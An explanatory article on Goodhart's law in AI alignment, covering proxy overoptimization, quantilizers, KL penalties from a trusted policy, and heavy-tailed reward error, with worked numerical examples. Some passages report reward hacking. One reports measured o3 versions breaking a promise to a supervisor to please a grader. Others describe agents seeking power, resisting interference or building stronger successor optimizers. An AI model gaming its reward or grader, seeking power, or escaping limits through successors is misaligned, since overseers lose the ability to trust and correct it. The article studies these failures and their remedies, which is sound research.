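# Proposed remedies for Goodhart's law in AI alignment: quantilizers, penalties for leaving trusted behaviour, and uncertainty about the reward

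## How optimizing a proxy goes wrong

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) attributes that version to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of exams. Marks track knowledge fairly well by default, but students with strong enough incentives will also raise their marks by cheating, which teaches them nothing.

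The law matters for AI because designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a score they can compute. In reinforcement learning, this score is called the reward, and the system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more of it. For language models, the reward comes from human annotations, labels from other AI models, or programs that check answers, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The reward from any of these sources can fail to match what the designers want.

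The true objective, U, is what the designers want but cannot fully write down or measure. The proxy, V, is the stated or learned objective that the system optimizes instead. An action is anything the system might do or output, and the proxy error, V − U, is how much the proxy overrates an action. The base distribution, γ, is a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a human or an earlier model would do. Optimizing V often raises U at first. Overoptimization is the stage at which raising V further lowers U.

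### A three-output example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways, here labelled A, B and C. U is the probability that the answer is acceptable. V is a flawed reward that is 60% based on U and 40% based on a feature unrelated to quality. C has far more of that feature than A or B.

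| Output | Base probability (γ) | True value (U) | Proxy score (V) | Proxy error (V − U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

A system that ignores the proxy V and samples from γ gets an average true value of 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. A system that maximizes V always returns C and gets only 0.4.

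This would be hard to notice in ordinary data. Under γ, the correlation between U and V is about 0.88, because A scores higher than B on both and C turns up only once in fifty draws. Since the reward does work for typical outputs, someone who checked it against a handful of them would conclude that it works in general.

A system can also do something between sampling and maximizing, such as drawing n outputs from γ and returning the one with the highest V. Average U peaks at 0.844 when n = 4, since four draws usually include an A and seldom include a C. With more draws, the system returns C more often, and average U falls to 0.741 at n = 19, slightly below its value at n = 1, and to 0.466 at n = 100. Average V keeps rising, from 0.552 at n = 1 to 0.637 at n = 100, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress despite the overoptimization past n = 4.

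### Regressional Goodhart

The example shows only one way a proxy can fail. The standard taxonomy is Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which describes a regulator who cannot act on U directly and so permits only states of the world in which V clears some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimization makes the statistical relationship between U and V collapse. The taxonomy lists four causes, several of which often operate at once: noise in the proxy (regressional), extreme conditions under which the old relationship fails (extremal), the regulator's own interventions (causal), and other agents with different goals (adversarial).

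In the regressional case the proxy is the true objective plus random noise. Selecting actions with high V then selects partly for high U and partly for lucky noise, so the chosen action is predictably worse than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact proxy. How large is the shortfall? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive it for the case in which U and the error are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, then

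E[U | V = v] = v × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(V − U)).

The left side is the expected true value of an action that scores v, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If U and the error have equal variance, an action that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and error accounts for the other half of the score on average. The highest-scoring action will tend to disappoint, but it is still the best choice because expected U rises with v, so this version of the problem involves no overoptimization.

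That comfort depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, as they do under a power law. As the online analysis *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains, a very high V can come from a high U, a large error, or a moderate amount of each. Under a normal distribution, each further step outwards is much less likely than the one before. Of outcomes at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high V therefore most likely includes some U. With heavy tails, each further step reduces the probability by a smaller proportion than the last, so a very high V most likely comes almost entirely from one source. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than U, that source is the error. Average U among the selected actions may rise at first, but under extreme selection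 it falls back to the average over all actions.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a more pessimistic result. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of U, then U and V become negatively correlated among the top-scoring actions, so pushing V higher tends to lower U. The paper also gives a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If ρ is the correlation between U and V over all actions, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). This limit is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995, which would be very hard for a learned reward to achieve.

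The weak point of both results is their assumption that the error is independent of U. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that real proxies fail in systematic ways. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with more lifelike dummies than humans. One author agreed that such failures probably matter more, but said the aim was to show that things can go wrong even with independent error.

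Dependence between the error and U can also make thin-tailed error unsafe. Suppose U is normally distributed, and the error is normal and fairly large for middling actions but zero for very good and very bad ones. Average U then stays bounded under hard selection, because the noisy middling actions supply nearly all the top scores. If the same noise applied to every action, average U would grow without limit, so making the proxy more accurate for the best actions makes the outcome worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where U is smallest. As selection on V increases, average U falls all the way to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. These constructed cases don't establish a general law, but they show that the outcome depends on which actions the error favours as well as on its overall spread.

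### Extremal Goodhart

In the extremal case, the relationship between V and U among the actions with the highest V differs from the one people observed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. First, the proxy may be too simple a model, fitted to a limited range. A straight line can describe a gentle curve well over a short stretch and badly beyond it, and selecting for high V leads beyond that stretch. Second, the underlying process may change. An instrument that measures wind speed may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the relationship between readings and storm damage in ordinary weather no longer holds in a gale.

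Gao and colleagues at OpenAI give an example from language models. Suppose the training data for a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, happen to contain only cases in which the longer answer is better. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher in every case. A language model optimized against it will then write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. The team reports seeing optimized models give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. They attribute most of the eventual fall in true quality in their measured overoptimization curves to extremal effects, because simple regressional noise cannot produce a fall.

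Output C in the three-output example fits this description. It is rare under γ and is the only output that the proxy overrates. A thousand samples would contain about twenty copies of it, enough for a careful auditor to notice. But a real language model can produce far more outputs than anyone could sample, and the one with the highest V may be so improbable under γ that no auditor would ever see it. This is why several proposed remedies are designed to keep the system near γ rather than to perfect V.

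Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why improvement comes before decline. In a small environment, each policy (a rule for choosing actions) corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid. The point's coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. U and V each correspond to a direction in that space. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving a policy from inside the solid in V's direction also raises U. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can then raise V only by moving along the surface, in a direction that may lower U. The direction changes again at each new face, and the new direction may also lower U.

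They also found that true reward dropped at some stage of optimization in 19.3% of 30,400 data points from simulated grids, trees and randomly generated environments. This is weak evidence about the rate for language models, because the environments were tiny and the proxies were random blends of reward functions that no human had tried to make good.

### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Causal Goodhart arises when V and U are correlated but intervening to raise V does not raise U. For example, a teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the measure without teaching anything. In subtler cases, V and U share a common cause. Gao and colleagues suggest that informative answers may tend to be both long and good, in which case padding an answer adds length without adding information. Changing an answer's length breaks the link between length and quality in a way that selecting among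 existing answers would not.

In the adversarial variant, another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's exploits the choice of metric. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In AI, the other agent may be the system being trained. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged their own models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

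More recent models do take account of who is grading them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic documents to change what versions of OpenAI's o3 model believed about their grader. Versions from later in a training run without safety training sided more with the grader against users and developers. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test in which finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

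### What a remedy needs to know

A better proxy helps, but there is reason to doubt that it can be enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model in which a sufficiently capable maximizer of V does worse than a policy chosen without any information about the reward, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about U. In the same model, even a crude proxy can raise performance above its starting point if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, which suggests that a flawed V is still useful to a system that optimizes it with restraint.

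One answer is to optimize less hard. A satisficer accepts any action that scores above a threshold, and a quantilizer draws at random from the better-scoring part of γ, a base distribution over actions. The quantilizer is safe only if γ is trustworthy, because its safety comes from choosing actions that were already plausible under γ.

Another remedy is to keep maximizing the proxy V but penalize the system for departing from the trusted behaviour γ. Developers usually measure the departure by KL divergence, an average measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This remedy requires both a sound γ and a limit on the proxy's error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high V under such a penalty while achieving no more of the true utility U than the base model.

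The remaining approach is to treat V as evidence about U and to act cautiously where V leaves U uncertain. Inverse Reward Design is the best-known example. This approach needs a good set of hypotheses about what U might be. In the three-output example, those hypotheses must include the possibility that C's score comes from the spurious feature. Otherwise, the system has no reason to be cautious about C.

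## Optimizing less hard: satisficers and quantilizers

If overoptimization comes from optimizing the proxy V too hard, an obvious remedy is to stop sooner. Mild optimization covers schemes that look for good actions without trying to find the highest-scoring one. The simplest is satisficing, which needs only a threshold for V.

A threshold limits the score an agent aims for, but not the means it uses to reach that score. In the three-output example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.6 may return A (0.62) or C (0.64), and nothing in its definition favours A. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a worse problem. A satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would score high enough to clear almost any threshold. Even for an agent whose goal is only a fixed number of paperclips, the surest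 way to get them may be to stop people from interfering.

### How a quantilizer works

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, replaces the threshold with a fraction of the trusted distribution γ. For a chosen q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer does the following:

1. It ranks the actions in γ by their proxy score V.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed add up to a probability of q under γ, splitting the last action if necessary.
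3. It draws one action at random from this top group, in proportion to the actions' probabilities under γ.

At q = 1 the agent imitates γ, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions γ could produce.

Suppose γ describes what people would do, the task is to reduce cancer, and V gives a high score to a plan that reduces it by spreading another fatal illness. People almost never do this, so the plan has very low probability under γ, and a quantilizer will seldom choose it however well it scores. MIRI applies the same reasoning to delegation. Building a maximizer is a good way to meet a satisficer's threshold, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is very unlikely under γ.

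### The guarantee

The selection step divides the probability of each action in the top group by q and sets all other probabilities to zero. (An action that straddles the boundary gets something in between.) If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning any harm that V leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

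expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designers don't know what the cost is. If people acting normally would cause some disaster once in a billion tries, a 0.01-quantilizer would cause it at most once in ten million tries.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets a higher expected V under the same guarantee. If an agent makes some action 50 times as likely as it is under γ, and only that action has a cost, the agent's expected cost is 50 times that of γ. To keep this multiple at or below 1/q whatever the costs are, the agent must keep every action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. The agent gets the most expected V within those limits by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next one,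 and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a q-quantilizer does.

In January 2016, Taylor recast this as an answer to Goodhart's law. Suppose V is an estimate of U that is wrong by at most k on average over γ, and an adversary picks the worst U that fits this description. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance under γ, V could overrate it by a million times k and the average error would still be only k, so a maximizer might choose an action far worse than V indicates. The strategy with the best worst case is a quantilizer for some value of q, or doing nothing if even that quantilizer can't guarantee a positive result.

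Assuming an adversary is reasonable even though nobody is choosing U to spite the agent. A maximizer searches for actions with high V, and the actions that V overrates most are disproportionately likely to rank at the top of that search, which is where an adversary would have put the errors.

### The three-output example again

In the three-output example, C has the highest V, followed by A and then B. C has probability 0.02 under γ, so a 0.5-quantilizer takes all of C and fills the remaining 0.48 of probability with A. It returns C 4% of the time and A 96%.

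| q | Chance of C | Average V | Guaranteed minimum for average U | Actual average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.547 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.611 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 0.40 |

The guaranteed minimum is average V minus 1/q times the expected overrating under γ, which counts only outputs that V overrates. C is the only such output. It has probability 0.02 under γ and V overrates it by 0.24, so the expected overrating is 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048. Most of the actual results are much better than the minimum because V underrates A.

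Returning the best of n samples from γ is similarly limited, since it makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under γ. With n = 4, it gave an average U of 0.844, compared with 0.86 for a quantilizer with the matching q of 0.25.

Choosing q is harder than the table suggests, because the designers don't know U or how common C is. Without both, they can't work out that the best value here is 0.51, or that below about 0.064 the quantilizer does worse than plain sampling from γ. The rough rule from El-Mhamdi and Hoang needs only the correlation between U and V. At this example's correlation of 0.88, it gives a recommended minimum q of about 0.54, which is close to the best value. The match is partly luck, because the rule is for thick-tailed errors that are independent of U.

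### When the proxy underrates good actions

The guarantee counts only the harm that V misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens when V can miss benefits too. In his setting, the designers know only that V doesn't overrate γ by more than k on average, after overrated and underrated actions have partly cancelled out. If V never underrates any action by more than c, then

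average U under Q ≥ average V under Q − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The last term is new, and it grows without limit as c grows. Suppose γ contains two equally likely actions. One scores 10 on V but is really worth 1,010, and the other scores 11 but is really worth −989. V is right about γ on average, so k is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer always picks the action that scores 11, so it gets −989 without the chance of 1,010 that offset this loss in γ.

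Carey proves that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the amount by which V underrates actions is limited but the amount by which it overrates them is not. If only the overrating is limited, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing V or imitating γ, never from anything in between. If neither is limited, only exact imitation is safe, because any departure from γ makes some action rarer and another more common, and V could be underrating the first and overrating the second by any amount.

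How much this matters depends on the task. An upper limit is plausible for a narrow job, such as sorting parcels, where success has limited value. It is much less plausible for actions with long chains of consequences, where an ordinary decision may turn out very well or very badly for reasons that V doesn't capture. Taylor had already identified this as a weakness of quantilizers.

Carey's theorems also count against a common way of combining imitation with optimization, which is to choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of V and similarity to the demonstrations. If the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has zero probability under γ, so the guarantee does not limit how bad that action might be. A quantilizer avoids this problem by choosing its action at random.

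### Experiments

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested a close relative of the quantilizer on a small grid. The grid had one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Their agent explored the grid, picked at random among the tiles whose displayed reward cleared a threshold, then went to that tile and stayed there. The team ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps per run.

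Randomizing works here to the extent that good high-scoring options outnumber bad ones. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, collected an average displayed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of 0.009, because it sat on the corrupt tile. The randomizing agent got a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on its threshold, which is roughly what an even draw among five high-scoring tiles, four of them good, would give. With only one goal tile, the randomizing agent's true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely from run to run, since an agent that drew the corrupt tile stayed there.

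Carey used harder tasks and human demonstrations. He adapted three standard environments so that the proxy differed from the true objective:

| Environment | Proxy (V) | True objective (U) | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
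| Video Pinball | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball | 380 |

He made his quantilizers by training networks to copy only the demonstrations in the top fraction q by proxy score. Using five random seeds, he compared them with networks that copied all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true objective in all three environments. Plain imitation did too, so it is the more informative baseline. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The Video Pinball result fits the theory poorly, because that is the only environment where the proxy never underrates an action and the guarantee therefore applies.

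But the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximated one from a limited sample. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little to learn from, compared with 38 in Hopper. That may explain the pattern, but five seeds in three simple environments are too little evidence to be sure. These experiments give good reason to think that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but little reason to think it usually improves on copying people.

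### Where γ comes from

A trustworthy γ is hard to build. If it is a learned model of human behaviour, it includes the model's mistakes. When a person would almost certainly respond to a situation in one way, the unusual actions in the model's distribution reflect quirks of the learning algorithm more than anything a person might do. A quantilizer with a small q may select those actions.

The range of plans that γ covers also matters because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, many different plans can exploit the same flaw. If there are a thousand routes to one corrupt source of reward, the top-scoring plans may all lead there, in which case choosing among them at random does not help. They propose making sure that the candidate plans draw their reward from different places, but describe their general algorithm for doing this as impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy.

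### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers only a single decision. An agent that quantilizes many decisions separately can multiply its risk with each one. Taylor illustrates this with two identical games in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and γ is uniform. An agent with q = 0.125 always names at least 0.875 in each game, while two numbers drawn from γ are both that high only once in 64 plays on average. If all the hidden harm comes from that combination, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that of γ, rather than 8 times. After 20 decisions at q = 0.5, the multiple could reach about a million.

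One remedy is to quantilize over whole plans, which keeps the total multiple at 1/q. But the agent must then divide its optimization among all its decisions. If it spreads a total multiple of 100 evenly over 100 decisions, it can make its preferred option only about 4.7% more likely each time, so it barely improves on γ.

Another option is to assume that the costs of separate decisions add up. The total expected cost is then at most 1/q times the cost under γ, even if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. Taylor gives an example of how this assumption can fail. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and under γ each is equally likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ, so the additive assumption implies at most twice the cost. Yet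 the trades could form the code of a dangerous AI. Taylor doesn't expect separate quantilization to produce that sequence, but she points out that the additive assumption would permit an agent that did.

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy offered a more general treatment for Markov decision processes, in which each action moves the world from one state to another with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. She attaches the hidden cost to states and limits how often the agent visits each one. If k is the average hidden cost under the trusted policy, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes

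average V − k × (the largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's time in that state to the trusted policy's time in it).

Small departures from the trusted policy γ can no longer add up without a penalty, because if they lead to a state that γ rarely visits, the ratio for that state becomes large. Kosoy also showed that an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

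Her result requires a finite environment that the agent already understands, and each cost must depend only on an individual state. In the trading example, each state would have to include the whole record of past trades. The number of states would then double every minute, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would be too slow.

### Successors and power-seeking

Quantilizing is a rule for choosing actions, and it places no requirement on any new system that those actions create. A quantilizer that writes a successor or modifies itself has no particular reason to make the new system quantilize, since a maximizer would usually achieve a higher V. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, finds existing answers to extremal Goodhart unsatisfying, and the creation of successors is one case where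 quantilizing looks weak.

MIRI replies that building a maximizer is rare under γ. This is true if γ describes how an office clerk acts, but a machine learning engineer routinely trains powerful optimizers. If γ describes the engineer, a quantilizer will favor the actions that produce the most effective ones.

Mild optimizers may still seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency doesn't depend on maximizing. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and eventually reach a cherry or an apple. For any scoring of the three outcomes that puts death first, swapping death's score with the cherry's or the apple's gives two other scorings under which survival is best. Most ways of assigning the scores therefore favour staying alive, because survival leads to more outcomes. The same argument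 applies to any decision procedure whose choice changes when the scores are swapped in this way, including satisficers and some quantilizers.

For quantilizers, however, the proof assumes that γ is uniform, so that every plan is equally likely to begin with. If γ instead gives seizing power a one-in-a-million chance, a 0.01-quantilizer will seize power with probability at most one in ten thousand, whatever V rewards. The theorem is therefore a good argument against quantilizing over arbitrary plans, but a much weaker one against quantilizing over human behaviour. The difficulty there is still to obtain such a γ.

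### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

A 2021 post on the discussion site LessWrong, listed in its *Quantilization* index, equates a quantilizer with an optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. The limit is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million.

The argument works in both directions. Suppose γ consists of random bit strings that each encode a strategy. Each n-bit strategy makes up roughly a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of γ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q scores at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, if a random list of strategies is a few times 2ⁿ entries long, at least one entry will almost certainly be in the top 2⁻ⁿ. An optimizer can identify that entry by its position in the list, which takes about n bits. The post's author concluded that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting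 its outputs and had not been satisfied.

The equivalence concerns how well the two agents score on V, so it doesn't show that they cause the same hidden harm. It also relies on a γ in which short programs are fairly common, including any short program that launches a dangerous optimizer. Under a γ based on human behaviour, the same program might be extremely rare. The argument does establish that a small q provides no safety by itself.

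### Later work

According to LessWrong, quantilizers are still more a theoretical tool than "a practical buildable design". Some later work returns to satisficing. In 2023, Jobst Heitzig proposed a project on AI "that satisfies without overdoing it", and a series of posts on aspiration-based designs followed in 2024. These designs give the agent a target level to meet instead of a quantity to maximize.

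A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports mild optimization more generally by showing that a crude proxy can still help a restrained agent. The agent starts with an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing specific about the reward or the environment. It then trades off the proxy V against KL divergence from that mixture. If some of those policies are in fact better than others, then however strict the limit on how much information V carries about the true reward U, some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimization will improve on the mixture.

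The theorem proves only that such a combination exists. It gives designers no way to find the right optimization strength for the proxy they have, and for a poor proxy there may be no right strength. Weaker optimization also limits the good the agent can do.

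## Penalizing departure from a trusted policy

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become than it is under γ. Developers of language models more often keep maximizing the proxy V but penalize the system for moving away from γ. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), V is usually a reward model's score, and γ is the language model before RLHF.

The usual charge is the KL divergence. If π is the system's policy, with π(a) the probability that it takes action a, then

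KL(π‖γ) = the sum over all actions of π(a) × ln(π(a)/γ(a)).

The logarithm measures how much more likely π makes an action than γ does, and the sum averages this over the actions π takes. The unit is the nat. A policy that only takes actions it has made 10 times as likely is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from γ. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average V under π − β × KL(π‖γ),

where β sets the price of each nat. The solution is

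π*(a) = γ(a) × exp(V(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which then equals β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π*.

A large β keeps the policy near γ, and a small one turns it into a maximizer. In the three-output example, where C is the rare answer that V overrates, the results are as follows:

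| β | Distance from γ (nats) | Chance of C | Average V | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Average U peaks at 0.862 when β is about 0.035. Below about 0.008, the penalized system does worse than plain sampling from γ.

### What a KL limit permits

Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under γ. A 0.1-quantilizer makes any outcome at most 10 times as likely as it is under γ, so the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from γ is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. But a policy constrained only by that KL limit can cause the disaster about 20% of the time, 20,000 times the quantilizer's maximum.

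The gap arises because KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Raising the chance of the disaster from one in a million to one in five makes it 200,000 times as likely, but the natural logarithm of 200,000 is only 12.2. That 12.2 counts only in the fifth of cases where the disaster happens, so it adds about 2.4 nats to the divergence. The total is slightly lower because everything else becomes slightly rarer. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the three-output example, where at β = 0.005 the policy is 2.3 nats from γ and returns C 69% of the time, compared with 20% for the 0.1-quantilizer.

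A KL budget therefore protects against rare disasters only if V gives the system no strong reason to spend the budget on them.

### How far is too far?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a language model moves away from γ. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people and treated its score as U. Smaller reward models, trained on its labels, served as V. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from γ, the gain in average U closely followed

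- d × (a − b × d) when the system returned the best of n samples
- d × (a − b × ln d) under reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall. The team chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats from γ, and used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats from γ.

Their result for the penalty was discouraging. Runs with different values of β all lay on the same curve of U against distance. A larger β only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping sooner would have done. At any given distance, the penalized runs had a higher V but no higher U. The team warned that this result might depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe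 distance for another.

The second formula also holds for methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula fits their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization.

None of this told developers how large a budget their data could support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer for a simple model in which the true values of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget, M the number of human comparisons, and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, then

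gain in average U ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

This formula follows from two limits. First, a policy within K nats of γ can't beat the average by more than σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the gain can't exceed that of the best relevant response, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The budget should therefore grow roughly as ln(pM). With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 justifies about 4.6 more nats and raises the ceiling on the gain by about a quarter.

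The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as U and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain followed √(ln M) closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model instead of training a new policy.

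Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point where optimization turns harmful, because nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and what developers intend. The new scaling law only partly answers this objection. It gives the rate at which a budget should grow, but finding the actual peak still required a reward model that could stand in for U. Developers can find the peak only to the extent that they can measure U some other way, such as by having people check samples during training.

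### Heavy-tailed error

With some kinds of error, even a very small KL limit is too loose. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if V is heavy-tailed under γ, then for any target average V and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The construction picks a very high score t and raises the chance of scoring above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to average V, since the policy scores t or more in a fraction c/t of cases. The KL divergence from γ is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that chance rises. Suppose the chance of scoring above t under γ is 1/t³, and take c = 100 and t = one million. The policy must raise a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴. The logarithm of that ratio is 32, and multiplying it by 10⁻⁴ gives a divergence of about 0.003 nats. Under an exponential tail, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a divergence of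 about 100 nats.

The policy behaves like γ the other 9,999 times, so it can't improve U much in those cases. If U is light-tailed, a small KL divergence also limits how much U can gain in the rare cases when the policy departs from γ. The increase in V then comes entirely from error. The formula for π* also fails when V is heavy-tailed, because Z is infinite at every β.

Light-tailed error is safer if it is also independent of U. If U also has no upper limit, average U under the best penalized policy then grows without bound as β approaches zero. Independence matters because a small β still does harm in the three-output example, even though C's error is bounded. The heavy-tailed result doesn't need independence, but it proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. According to the paper, training is more likely to find them when developers hold KL at a fixed target,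 because the system can then make its rare exploits more extreme without increasing the penalty. Capping V prevents this particular failure.

To see which case applies in practice, the team tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also tested the larger model on 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. The score distributions mostly looked normal, but the larger model's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous. The team then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats, while adding less than 0.03 to the average reward.

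That is reassuring about those two models, but it is indirect evidence about the error, because the team couldn't observe the error separately from U. Rewards from other sources, such as profit, could also have much heavier tails.

### When γ is only an imitation

In practice γ is a model trained to imitate people, which weakens both KL penalties and quantilizers. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitation model without behaving like the people it was trained to imitate.

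For example, suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitation presses it once in a thousand tries because its training data can't rule that out. A system that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, and the people's divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats. Yet the system's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes presses the button and they never do. Training the imitation makes the people's divergence from it small, but safety depends on the imitation's divergence from the people.

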